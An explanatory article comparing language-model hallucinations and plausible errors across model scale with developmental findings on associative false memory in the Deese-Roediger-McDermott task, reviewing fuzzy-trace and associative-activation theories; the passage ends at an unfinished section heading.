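# Do larger language models make more plausible errors, as older children and adults do in false-memory tests?

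## What is an associative false memory, and what would match it in a language model?

In an associative false memory, a person remembers something that never happened because it is related in meaning to things that did. Someone who has just heard the words *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream* may feel sure they also heard *sleep*. Psychologists have studied these errors for decades using word lists. Older children and adults make more of them than young children do, although most kinds of false memory become rarer as children grow up. The leading explanations attribute the increase to older children and adults knowing more about what words mean, which makes these errors more likely.

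Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come in different sizes. Larger ones hold more knowledge, but models of every size sometimes produce wrong answers that sound right. Whether these errors are like people's false memories depends a good deal on which errors one counts.

### One list, from study to test

The standard test of associative false memory is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. James Deese published the original in 1959, to little notice, and Roediger and McDermott (1995) revived and extended it in *Creating False Memories*. To build each list, they took a common word, such as *chair*, and looked up the words people most often say in response to it. The list for *chair* was table, sit, legs, seat, soft, desk, arm, sofa, wood, cushion, rest, stool. The list omits *chair* itself, which is called the critical lure.

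In the first experiment, 36 undergraduates listened to six such lists, at about one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list, they had 2.5 minutes to write down the words they remembered and were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the studied words. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. Wild guessing cannot explain this, because other wrong words appeared on only 14% of the lists.

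The students took a recognition test a few minutes after the last list. For the chair list, the test contained two studied words, two weaker associates the students had not heard (*couch* and *floor*), two unrelated words and, at the end, *chair*. The students rated each word from 1 (sure it was new) to 4 (sure it was old, meaning it had been on a list). A rating of 3 or 4 counted as "old".

| Type of word | Called "old" | Called "old" and sure of it |
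|---|---|---|
| Studied words | 86% | 75% |
| Critical lures | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related words, not studied | 21% | near 0% |
| Unrelated words, not studied | 2% | near 0% |

The students accepted the lures almost exactly as often as the words they had heard, though with somewhat less certainty. In a second experiment, which used 24 lists of 15 words each, false recall of the lure rose to 55%.

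These rates are high partly because Roediger and McDermott began with lists that had worked unusually well for Deese. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott later tested 36 lists built to produce the error and found that they varied widely in how often they produced it. A review by Coburn, Dogra and colleagues (2021), *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, gives a range of 27% to 84% for false recognition across 36 lists. So there is no single adult rate, and comparing two groups means little unless both study the same lists.

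Nobody suggests the wrong word to participants in the DRM task, whereas in the misinformation effect people come to remember a false detail that someone gave them after the event. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* reports that a person's DRM errors are unrelated to their susceptibility to misinformation, so findings about one kind of error do not apply to the other.

### Did they remember it, or only think it likely?

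Calling a word "old" is a hit if the word was studied and a false alarm if it wasn't. Response bias is a person's general readiness to say "old", regardless of what they remember. A liberal bias raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and a conservative bias lowers both. Someone who called every word "old" would score 100% on both without showing any memory. The test includes unrelated words to check for this bias. A false-alarm rate of 2% for them rules out a general habit of saying "old", and many later studies adjust the lure score for how often people accept other kinds of unstudied words.

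It does not rule out a bias specific to the lures. People may notice that *chair* fits the list, judge that it was probably there, and say "old" without remembering it. Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, argued for this explanation after adding lists that did contain the critical word. Their participants called the critical word "old" 97% of the time when they had heard it and 81% when they had not. For unrelated words, the figures were 60% and 11%. Signal-detection theory separates sensitivity (how well a person tells studied from unstudied words) from the criterion (how much evidence the person requires before saying "old"). Sensitivity was about the same for the different types of word, but the criterion was far lower for critical words.

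Wixted and Stretch (2000), in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory*, replied that genuine false memories would produce the same numbers. They wrote the strength of evidence for a word as S = P + A, where P comes from hearing the word and A from its association with the other words on the list. For example, P could be 1 for a word that was on the list and 0 for one that was not, and A could be 2 for critical words, 1 for ordinary list words and 0 for unrelated words. A critical word that was not on the list would then have strength 0 + 2 = 2, and an ordinary word that was on the list would have 1 + 1 = 2. A person who says "old" to anything above 1.5 would accept both equally often.

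That person uses one criterion throughout, but the standard formula gives several values for it because it measures the criterion from the midpoint between heard and unheard words of the same type. A criterion of 1.5 looks liberal for critical words, where the midpoint is 2.5, and conservative for unrelated words, where the midpoint is 0.5. The bias figures therefore can't show whether the criterion changed between word types.

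Other evidence makes false memory look like the better account of most of these errors. Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *False alarms about false memories*, pointed to experiments in which people kept accepting lures after a full explanation of the trick. Participants also often say that they remember hearing the word, rather than just knowing it was there. In Miller and Wolford's own data, they said so for 44% of the unheard critical words and 80% of the heard ones, a gap which suggests that the experience is often weaker than a real memory.

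According to fuzzy-trace theory, one of the two main explanations that Coburn and colleagues review, people store a verbatim trace of the exact words and a gist trace of their meaning. *Chair* matches the gist trace of its list but has no verbatim trace.

### Language models and what they store

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text and writes by picking one word after another. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the text well. Later training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions.

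Scale means a model's number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used to train it. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) notes that developers often do not disclose the parameter counts of closed models, which makes these models hard to include in comparisons by size.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without the relevant text in front of it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes closed-book tests of this knowledge, in which the model fills a gap in a factual sentence without an outside source. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that closed-book accuracy rose with size among models from one family, while a passage containing the answer helped the smaller models more. For a rough idea of capacity, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits of knowledge per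 parameter, based on experiments with made-up facts. On that estimate, a model with ten times the parameters would hold ten times as many facts.

So model size is only a loose analogue of age in the memory experiments. Explanations of the age trend rely on knowledge of how words and concepts are related. A closed-book exam measures knowledge of separate facts, and a model could learn many more of them without changing how it relates *table* to *chair*.

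### Hallucinations and plausible errors

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A correct answer is "Production Guild of Great Britain".

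It is better to measure plausibility as a separate property of errors than to build it into the definition of hallucination, as many writers do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), for instance, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". That definition is harmless in ordinary use, but it makes the plausible share of hallucinations 100% for models of every size, so it can't be used to test whether the share changes with scale. A plausible error is a wrong answer that is of the right kind and close in meaning to the correct one. *Sydney* is a plausible error for the capital of Australia, but *Tuesday* is not. Real cases are seldom so clear, and results can depend on how a study measures closeness.

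There is reason to expect the mix of errors to change with scale. Spelling follows regular patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the fraction of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI says that spelling errors disappear with scale. If a larger model stops misspelling words but still gives wrong birthdays, its errors become more plausible on average even though it makes no new ones.

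Roediger and McDermott's students were wrong about whether they had heard the word *chair* a few minutes earlier, not about chairs themselves. The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Putting the chair list into a prompt and asking whether *chair* was on it would test for an intrinsic error, and is the closest copy of the DRM task. A wrong birthday is an extrinsic error, and it resembles the human experiment less because the training text has to stand in for the studied list.

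### Four claims about larger models

It is easy to slide between four different claims:

- Larger models make fewer errors.
- A larger share of their errors is plausible.
- They make more plausible errors in number.
- Their errors are harder to detect.

An invented example shows how far these can come apart. A small and a large model each answer the same 100 questions.

| Invented figures | Small model | Large model |
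|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 20 |
| Plausible wrong answers | 20 | 16 |
| Implausible wrong answers | 40 | 4 |
| Plausible share of wrong answers | 33% | 80% |

The large model makes fewer plausible errors than the small one, 16 instead of 20, but their share of all errors rises from 33% to 80% because implausible errors fall faster. Someone who looked only at the wrong answers would wrongly conclude that the large model was much more prone to plausible error.

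To work out how many false answers will get past a checker, a user needs to know both the share of errors it catches and the base rate of errors, which is the proportion of all answers that are wrong before any checking. In the invented example, the base rate is 60% for the small model and 20% for the large one. Suppose a checker catches every implausible error and half of the plausible ones. It catches 50 of the small model's 60 errors (83%) and 12 of the large model's 20 (60%). The large model's errors are harder to detect as a group because a larger share of them are plausible, although individual plausible errors are no harder to spot than before. Still, only 8 of the large model's errors get past the checker, against 10 of the small model's, because the large model makes fewer errors to begin with.

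Both invented models answer every question, but real models often abstain, meaning that they decline to answer or say they don't know. Abstaining works somewhat like a conservative response bias in a memory test. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but o4-mini makes almost three times as many errors. If a larger model makes more errors than a smaller one, part of the reason may be that it abstains less, much as a person with a liberal bias accepts more lures without having a worse memory.

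The human finding is of the third kind, a rise in number. Each DRM list gives everyone one critical lure to accept or reject. *Working Memory Beats Age* describes the standard result, which is that younger children recall or recognise fewer of these lures than older children and adults do. The large model in the invented example would not match this, despite its 80%. It would have to make more than 20 plausible errors on the same 100 questions. It could do so while making fewer errors overall. With 30 wrong answers, 25 of them plausible, it would make half as many errors as the small model and still show the human pattern.

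## Do older children and adults have more associative false memories than young children?

Since the 1970s, most specialists in children's memory would have expected the answer to be no. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (Rosendaul, Su and Ceci, 2023) describes a consensus that memory becomes harder to distort as children grow up. Fuzzy-trace theory predicted that associative false memories would be an exception.

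The theory attributes the error to the gist trace. A listener can form a gist trace for the *chair* list only by connecting the meanings of *table*, *sit*, *legs* and the other words while hearing them. A 5-year-old may know all of these words and still not connect them. Young children should therefore make this error less often than adults, even though they remember less of nearly everything else.

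The prediction could easily have failed, because verbatim memory also improves with age, and a clear memory of the words on the list helps people reject a word that merely fits. If that improvement had mattered more, false memories would have fallen with age, as they usually do. Psychologists call a rise with age a developmental reversal because it runs against this trend.

### The first tests and the size of the rise

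Brainerd, Reyna and Forrest (2002), in *Are Young Children Susceptible to the False–Memory Illusion?*, tested the prediction in three studies with 282 participants in all. Young children hardly showed the effect, and even in early adolescence the rate was still below the adult level. According to the summary of these results by McGeown, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *What factors underlie children’s susceptibility to semantic and phonological false memories?*, the 5- and 7-year-olds falsely recalled almost no critical lures, and the 5-year-olds falsely recognised fewer than 11-year-olds and young adults did. Brainerd and colleagues suggested that young children may fail to "get the gist" of the lists.

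Not every early experiment found that associative false memories increase with age. In one that compared 5-year-olds, 7-year-olds and adults, the 5-year-olds falsely recalled more than the adults did, and false recognition of lures did not differ by age.

A larger experiment from a different laboratory measured false-memory rates at four ages. Howe, Wimmer and colleagues (2009), in *An Associative-Activation Theory of Children’s and Adults’ Memory Illusions*, tested 250 children and 60 university students. Each participant heard twelve lists of 14 words, one word every three seconds. After each list, they circled pairs of letters for 30 seconds and then said aloud the words they remembered. Six lists were DRM lists, and the other six were category lists, such as kinds of fruit, where the critical lure was the most typical member of the category.

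| Age | Participants | Studied words recalled | Critical lures recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86 | 18% | 14% |
| 7 | 80 | 30% | 25% |
| 11 | 84 | 43% | 34% |
| 18 | 60 | 67% | 41% |

Lure recall roughly tripled between ages 5 and 18, and the increase from each age group to the next was statistically significant. These percentages average over category lists and DRM lists. Children falsely recalled more lures from category lists than from DRM lists, while adults showed no difference, so the rise with age was steeper on DRM lists alone than in the average. True and false recall also both rose with age in the paper's second experiment.

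The rates for the two youngest groups, 14% and 25%, are well above the near-zero recall that Brainerd and colleagues found in 2002. Some of that gap may come from the category lists. Children's rates, like adults', depend on the lists a researcher chooses. The direction of the age difference is much better established than its size.

Howe and colleagues prefer a different explanation of the rise, in which each word on a list directly activates its associates in memory. Both theories predict that false recall increases with age, so we can't tell from the rates in the table which is right.

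### Do adults just remember more of everything?

In these results, the older participants recalled more lures, but they also recalled far more of the studied words. Someone who says more words has more chances to say a wrong one. A fairer comparison would use a task on which children and adults remember the studied words equally well.

In *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* (2023), children and adults studied lists of eight related words and took a recognition test a few seconds later. Both groups gave the same percentage of correct responses, well above chance, but the adults had a higher proportion of false memories, so better memory for the list can't explain the difference.

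The experiment also addressed the older dispute about whether people remember the lure or only judge that it was probably there. The researchers fitted a statistical model that separates phantom recollection, a vivid but mistaken experience of remembering the word, from vaguer impressions and guesses. Phantom recollection accounted for half of the adults' false memories, a vague sense of the gist for 2%, and guessing for the rest. The children were less prone to phantom recollection. So false experiences of remembering seem to explain part of the increase with age, although the exact split depends on the model's assumptions. Nearly half of the adults' errors were still guesses, so how readily people say "old" could also explain some false memories.

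### What the youngest children lack

If young children really do not connect the words on a list, their errors should differ from adults' errors in more than number. Brainerd, Forrest and colleagues (2006), in *Development of the False-Memory Illusion*, looked for such differences in children aged 6 to 14, some with learning disabilities and some without. They examined six effects that researchers had found in adults:

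- **List strength:** some lists produce many more false memories than others.
- **Recall inflation:** trying to recall a list makes people more likely to accept its lure on a later recognition test.
- **Delayed inflation:** false memories become more common after a delay.
- **Delayed stability:** false memories hold steady over a delay while true memories fade.
- **Thematic intrusion:** the wrong words that people recall tend to fit the theme of the list.
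- **True-false dissociation:** true and false memory do not simply rise and fall together.

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that key false-memory effects will be absent in young children and in children with learning disabilities, and the results were consistent with this. In the most direct comparison of age trends, McGeown and colleagues report that false recall rose between ages 7 and 11 in children without learning disabilities but not in those with them.

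The disabled children also recalled fewer of the real words, so their low rate of false recall might reflect poor memory in general. McGeown and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Weekes and others that makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. It tested 9- and 11-year-olds, some of whom could read individual words normally but understood poorly what they read. These poor comprehenders had fewer false memories than normal readers after lists of words with related meanings, but not after lists of similar-sounding words.

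In an independent check on list strength, Howe and colleagues varied how readily the words on a list bring the lure to mind. Across all ages, participants falsely recalled 35% of the lures from strong lists and 15% of those from weak ones. The 7-year-olds, the 11-year-olds and the adults all showed this difference, but the 5-year-olds did not. The 5-year-olds' overall rate was only 14%, which left little room for a lower rate on the weak lists but plenty of room for a higher rate on the strong ones.

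In their 2006 research, Brainerd and colleagues also tried to produce the error in children who would normally avoid it. When they told children beforehand that the words would have similar meanings, false memories increased. The increase was larger for 6- and 11-year-olds than for 14-year-olds, as expected if the older children were already making the connection unprompted. Howe and colleagues doubt this interpretation. They ask how an instruction to look for a theme could help children who have trouble extracting one, and suggest that it may instead prompt children to use links between words they already have. On either interpretation, the younger children had some of the knowledge they needed but did not use it without prompting.

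Age itself may matter less than the abilities that develop with it. In McGeown and colleagues' own experiment, 70 children aged 8 to 11 heard ten lists of nine words. Age did not predict how many lures they recalled. Children who scored higher on a test of explaining what three things have in common, such as peas, cabbages and carrots, falsely recalled more lures, while those who were better at repeating strings of digits recalled fewer. Three years is a narrow age range, so the lack of an age effect here doesn't contradict the large differences between 5-year-olds and adults.

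### The kind of error changes too

Counting only critical lures leaves out the other wrong words that children recall. *False Memories in Children* reports an experiment that sorted these errors by type, using a modified DRM task with 5-, 8- and 11-year-olds. The 5-year-olds were more likely to falsely recall words that rhymed with studied words than unrelated words. The 8-year-olds' errors were equally likely to be rhyming, related in meaning or unrelated. The 11-year-olds' errors were mostly words related in meaning.

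So both the number and the share of errors that are close in meaning to the list increase with age. The younger children's errors weren't random, however. A 5-year-old who hears *bed* and later recalls *red* has remembered part of the word's sound. McGeown and colleagues describe another experiment, by Holliday and Weekes, in which false recognition increased with age for lists of words with related meanings and decreased for lists of similar-sounding words. That contrast is not fully settled, because a later study found that false recall also increased with age when all the words on a list sounded like a single lure.

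### How far the finding extends

Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci (2008) reviewed the experiments in *Developmental Reversals in False Memory* and concluded that increases in false memories with age "are the rule" when the memories come from connections of meaning between events. They also concluded that getting better at forming these connections is necessary and sufficient for the increase. Howe and colleagues accept the first conclusion but dispute the second.

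Brainerd and Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, ran the first tests and reviewed the evidence, so results from other groups are especially useful as independent evidence. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* (2016) reports four experiments with children and adults. The experiments tested six predictions of a reversal on DRM lists, counting neutral and negative lists separately, and the results confirmed all six.

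The rise with age extends beyond lists of spoken words. Howe and Otgaar (2022), in *The Counterintuitive Course of False Memory Development During Childhood*, cite the same rise with lists of pictures, with stories that contain DRM words, and across the two languages of bilingual people. The rise is smaller when researchers build lists to suit each age group, but it does not disappear.

*Who is the better eyewitness?* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Lyons, Ghetti and Cornoldi that used photographs of familiar events, such as a meal in a restaurant. Some photographs showed an effect without its cause. For example, a person might be wiping up water, but no picture showed anyone knocking over the glass. Children aged 6 to 10 and adults then said which pictures they had seen. False memories of the missing cause became more common with age. The task is closer to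 everyday memory than a word list is, because participants filled in a sensible explanation for what they saw.

Otgaar and colleagues also report exceptions from their own laboratory. When participants saw a scene, such as a beach, with a typical object left out, children falsely remembered the object more often than adults did, and the result was the same with videos. They suggest that the pictures made the theme obvious enough for children to grasp it, which would explain why children had as many false memories as adults but explains less well why they had more.

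### "Old", or "new but similar"?

When participants judge only whether a word is old, adults look worse than children at dealing with lures. Brainerd, Reyna and Holliday (2018), in *Developmental Reversals in False Memory*, added a second question in four experiments with 6-, 10- and 14-year-olds and adults. After studying DRM lists, half of the participants judged whether each test word was old, and the other half judged whether the same words were new but similar to words they had studied. For a critical lure, "yes" is the wrong answer to the first question and the right answer to the second.

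In all four experiments, adults were more likely than children to say "yes" wrongly when asked whether a lure was old, and also more likely to say "yes" correctly when asked whether it was new but similar. Brainerd and colleagues call this complementarity, and present it as the first true case in which memory for the same event becomes both more and less accurate as people grow up.

The two rates do not have to add up to 100%, because different people answered the two questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that children answer "yes" to each question for 30% of lures, while adults answer "yes" to one question for 55% and to the other for 60%. The adults' rates add up to 115%. One person could not sensibly call the same word both old and new, but two groups who each have a strong sense that the lures fit the list could easily produce these figures. A strong gist trace supports a "yes" to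 either question, because it makes *chair* feel as though it was on the list and also makes its similarity to *table* and *sit* obvious.

People can also reject a lure such as *sleepy* because they remember that the list contained *tired*, a process Coburn and colleagues describe as recollection rejection. A question about similarity may encourage this check.

The adults' higher rates of "yes" could also come from a bias towards saying "yes" to any word that fits the theme. If so, adults would also wrongly call more of the studied words "new but similar". The useful comparison is therefore between their answers to lures and to studied words.

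The ability to tell similar new words from old ones may also be short-lived. Coburn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned beforehand, with examples, that the test would include new words similar to the old ones. On lists with weak associations, they called the similar words new slightly more often than old. Ten days later, they could no longer tell the similar words from the old ones.

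### What happens after a delay

According to fuzzy-trace theory, gist traces outlast verbatim traces. If so, people who formed a gist trace should keep their false memories while their true memories fade, and children who never formed one should have few false memories to keep.

Recall experiments with adults support the first part fairly well. In one experiment that Coburn and colleagues review, participants heard five lists and recalled them immediately, a week later or three weeks later. Recall of the studied words fell over the three weeks, while recall of the lures held steady. In other experiments, recall of both fell over a week, but recall of the studied words fell faster at first. Lure recall does eventually fall. One comparison found that it was lower after two months than after two weeks, though it still exceeded recall of the studied words. Results from recognition tests are less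 consistent, and in some experiments true and false recognition declined at about the same rate.

Far fewer experiments have compared children of different ages. In one, 6- and 11-year-olds studied eight lists and took recognition tests immediately and two to three days later. The 11-year-olds had more false memories at both times, and only they showed delayed inflation. But Coburn and colleagues report that false memory declined over the delay in this experiment, so the increase cannot have applied to every measure. In another experiment, 5- and 8-year-olds took tests immediately and a week later. The older children had more false memories, and some errors persisted over the week.

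The difference between older and younger children therefore lasts for at least several days. It is less certain whether the difference widens, because there are few experiments and a group that starts with very few false memories can't lose many.

The balance between true and false memory can shift within seconds. In *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026) tested people on five-word lists either immediately or after 3, 9 or 27 seconds of distraction. As the delay grew, true recognition became less likely and false recognition more likely. They propose that people briefly hold the sound of the words in mind, which helps them recognise the real words and reject the lure. The experiment did not compare ages, but it suggests why the timing of the test matters in studies that do.

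### Does memory still become more accurate overall?

In recall, it generally does. Howe and colleagues' participants heard 168 words over the twelve lists, and each list had one critical lure. Converting the percentages into numbers of words gives these averages:

| Age | Studied words recalled, of 168 | Lures recalled, of 12 | Lures as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 1.7 | 5.3% |
| 7 | 50 | 3.0 | 5.6% |
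| 11 | 72 | 4.1 | 5.3% |
| 18 | 113 | 4.9 | 4.2% |

Adults recalled nearly three times as many critical lures as 5-year-olds, but almost four times as many words that were on the lists. Leaving out other wrong words, critical lures made up about the same share of the words recalled throughout childhood, and a slightly smaller share in adults.

In recognition tests, which age group gets more answers right depends partly on how many lures the test includes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that children correctly accept 70% of studied words and wrongly accept 30% of lures, while adults accept 80% and 60%. On a test with ten studied words and one lure, the adults would get 76% of their answers right and the children 70%. On a test with ten of each, the children would still get 70% right but the adults only 60%, even though neither group's memory had changed.

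In some experiments, adults are less accurate overall than children. Brainerd and colleagues noted in their 2008 review that a rise in false memory sometimes causes a net decline in accuracy. In the short-term experiment with 8- to 10-year-olds, the adults gave no more correct responses than the children and had more false memories.

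## Why would knowing more lead to more false memories?

Adults know more about words than 5-year-olds do, but they also differ in many other ways, so a rise in false memories with age doesn't prove that knowledge causes them. According to both fuzzy-trace theory and its main rival, associative-activation theory, knowledge of meaning does cause these errors, but the theories differ on how. The most direct tests change what people know, or how they use it, while keeping age the same.

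### Two traces that work against each other

In fuzzy-trace theory, verbatim and gist traces have opposite effects on false memory. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, give the example of someone who reads *pine*, *oak* and *willow* and later sees *maple* on a memory test. The gist trace (these were names of trees) supports accepting *maple*, while verbatim traces of the words they read support rejecting it.

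Both kinds of memory improve during childhood, so the theory predicts a rise in false memories only with the further assumption that gist memory matures more slowly and keeps improving for longer. When a dozen words on a list are all related to one lure, better gist memory can then increase false memories of the lure more than better verbatim memory reduces them.

By the same reasoning, false memories should fall with age when the words on a list share no theme, because older children have better verbatim memory but no stronger gist to mislead them. *Explaining developmental reversals in false memory* (2007) reports a test of this with children aged 6, 10 and 14. False memories of the same unstudied words rose with age when the children could connect the list words by meaning, and fell with age when they could not. Older children presumably knew the unstudied words better in both cases, so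 knowing a word well is not enough to produce a false memory of it.

### How researchers measure the two traces

Someone who calls *maple* "old" may seem to remember reading it, may find it vaguely familiar, or may be guessing. Conjoint recognition separates these possibilities by giving the same test under three instructions: accept only old words, accept only new words that are similar in meaning to old ones, or accept either kind. Its model has nine parameters, all probabilities.

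| Symbol | Name | What it is the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| I | Identity | A studied word brings back a verbatim trace of itself |
| E | Erroneous recollection rejection | If not, it brings back a verbatim trace of another studied word, and the person wrongly takes it for new |
| St | Semantic familiarity (studied words) | If neither happens, it feels familiar because it fits the gist |
| R | Recollection rejection | A lure brings back a verbatim trace of a related studied word, and the person knows the lure is new |
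| P | Phantom recollection | If not, the lure fits the gist so strongly that the person seems to remember it |
| Sr | Semantic familiarity (lures) | If neither happens, the lure feels familiar because it fits the gist |
| bV, bG, bVG | Bias | The person accepts a word for none of these reasons, under the "old", "similar" and "either" instructions |

Liu and Brainerd give these equations for the probability of accepting a lure:

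- **Old only:** (1 − R)P + (1 − R)(1 − P)Sr + (1 − R)(1 − P)(1 − Sr)bV
- **Similar only:** R + (1 − R)(1 − P)Sr + (1 − R)(1 − P)(1 − Sr)bG
- **Either:** R + (1 − R)P + (1 − R)(1 − P)Sr + (1 − R)(1 − P)(1 − Sr)bVG

The equations for studied words follow the same pattern:

- **Old only:** I + (1 − I)(1 − E)St + (1 − I)(1 − E)(1 − St)bV
- **Similar only:** (1 − I)E + (1 − I)(1 − E)St + (1 − I)(1 − E)(1 − St)bG
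- **Either:** I + (1 − I)E + (1 − I)(1 − E)St + (1 − I)(1 − E)(1 − St)bVG

For unrelated words, the probabilities are just bV, bG and bVG.

In an invented example, a child has R = 0.1, P = 0.1, Sr = 0.2 and a bias of 0.1 throughout. Out of 100 lures, 10 bring back a verbatim trace, and the child rejects them under the "old" instruction. Of the other 90, 9 produce a phantom recollection. Of the remaining 81, about 16 feel familiar, and the child accepts 6 or 7 of the rest by guessing. That makes about 32 false memories. The table compares this child with an adult, and with a child whose verbatim memory alone has reached the adult level.

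| Invented values | Child | Child with adult R | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sr | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lures accepted as "old" | 32% | 25% | 51% |
| Lures accepted as "similar" | 33% | 48% | 53% |
| Lures accepted as "either" | 42% | 55% | 81% |

Better verbatim memory alone lowers the false-memory rate from 32% to 25%. The adult rejects lures by recollection three times as often as the child, but has more false memories because P and Sr are also higher. The adult is also more likely to correctly accept a lure as "similar", the pattern Brainerd and colleagues called complementarity in their 2018 experiments.

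Researchers work backward from acceptance rates to parameters. The adult's exact rates in the example are 51.1%, 53.1% and 81.1%. Adding the "old" and "similar" rates and subtracting the "either" rate leaves 23.1%, the share of lures accepted through familiarity or guessing, since both lead to a "yes" under every instruction. Subtracting 23.1 from 53.1 gives R = 30%. Subtracting it from 51.1 leaves 28% for phantom recollection. Since 70% of lures escaped recollection rejection, P = 28/70 = 0.4. This calculation assumes equal guessing under all three instructions. In experiments, researchers usually assume only that bG equals bVG, which leaves eight parameters to fit nine rates and lets them check the fit.

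*Understanding Developmental Reversals in False Memory* (Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues, 2008) discusses Ghetti's proposal that the reversal depends on the growth of both phantom recollection (roughly P) and the ability to edit out false memories (roughly R). Phantom recollection can be common in DRM tests. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites an earlier experiment in which it accounted for 75% of false recognition of lures, compared with 24% for vague gist.

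Some evidence suggests that the parameters measure different things. Across 478 data sets that Liu and Brainerd cite, I and R tended to vary together, as did St and Sr, while P and E formed a third group. This supports a distinction between remembering details and sensing a theme, but it doesn't show that a separate gist trace must form before a false memory can occur.

### Associative-activation theory

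In Howe and colleagues' theory, hearing a word activates its concept in memory, and the activation spreads to related concepts. *Bed*, *rest* and *tired* each activate *sleep*, and the listener later mistakes *sleep* for a word on the list, without needing to work out the list's theme first.

On this account, false memories rise with age because children acquire more links between concepts, the links grow stronger, and activation becomes faster and more automatic. In *The Development of Automatic Associative Processes and Children’s False Memories*, Wimmer and Howe (2009) looked for these changes by asking children aged 5, 7 and 11 to say the first word that came to mind when they heard another. Older children answered faster and gave more meaningful associates. Wimmer and Howe attribute this speed to faster mental processing in general, so even in this theory knowledge is only part of what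 changes with age.

They also describe a 2005 experiment in which children heard a list and then learned that it was only for practice and they could forget it. These children recalled fewer lures than children who were not told this. Adults in a similar experiment recalled fewer of the studied words but just as many lures, as one would expect if lures come to adults' minds automatically. Coburn and colleagues report that divided attention also reduces false memories in children but not in adults. These findings support Howe's theory, but they don't count directly against fuzzy-trace theory, which makes no assumptions about automaticity.

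The two theories make different predictions about some changes to the lists. Howe and colleagues set them out as follows:

| Change | Fuzzy-trace theory | Associative-activation theory |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people the theme beforehand | More false recall, especially in younger children | More only if the theme's name itself brings the lure to mind |
| Use members of one category, such as fruit, instead of a DRM list | More false recall, especially in younger children | No change unless the links to the lure are stronger |
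| Choose list words with closer links to one another | More false recall, especially in younger children | Little or no change |

This is a rival's reading of fuzzy-trace theory, and the theory's supporters might not accept every entry. The two theories also differ less than they once did. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* describes a version of associative-activation theory in which related concepts activate "theme nodes" that can themselves lead to false memories. Both theories then predict more false memories for negative lists than for neutral ones, fuzzy-trace theory because a negative theme is easier to extract, and associative-activation theory because activation is spread over fewer theme nodes.

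### Does telling children the theme help?

In their first experiment, Howe and colleagues gave half of the participants a label before each list, such as "medical things" for the *doctor* list. Labels raised false recall from 26% to 35% on category lists but only from 26% to 27% on DRM lists, and younger children were no more affected than older participants. The category labels were much more strongly associated with their lures than the DRM labels were (0.34 against 0.13), so they may have increased false recall by activating the lures.

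A second experiment, with 210 new participants, used labels for which this difference was smaller (0.25 versus 0.11) and not statistically significant. These labels had no effect on either kind of list. Howe and colleagues say this supports their theory, but category labels with a strength of 0.25 should still have activated their lures somewhat, so the lack of any increase is a little hard for both sides to explain.

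Results from other laboratories are mixed. Holliday, Reyna and Brainerd found in 2008 that thematic labels increased false recall by similar amounts from age 7 to 13, although they had expected the effect to vary with age. In 2006, Howe found that category labels had no effect between ages 5 and 11. Only Brainerd and colleagues' general instruction to expect words with similar meanings helped younger children more than older ones, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. These experiments don't show that naming the theme is enough to make up for what young children lack.

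Howe and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. From some lists, they removed either the one word that most readily brought the lure to mind or several weaker words with the same combined strength. False recall fell from 44% on the full lists to 21% in both cases, though the total strength of the links to the lure fell by only 24%. Removing one word from a dozen or so should barely obscure a list's theme, but it halved the errors. A supporter of fuzzy-trace theory could reply that words with strong links to the lure also carry much of the gist, a possibility Howe and colleagues acknowledge.

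Their third experiment tried to separate the two with 77 children aged 5 to 11. Some lists had strong links among their words but weak links to the lure, and the others had the reverse. Children recalled more of the studied words from lists with strong internal links (40% against 31%), but had more false recall with lists strongly linked to the lure (14% against 6%). This suggests that links to the lure matter more for false recall, but it can't show that links within the list have no effect.

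Howe (2008), in *What is false memory development the development of?*, uses such findings to question whether better gist extraction causes any of the rise in false memories with age. For false recall, the evidence somewhat favours direct association.

### Lists made from children's own associations

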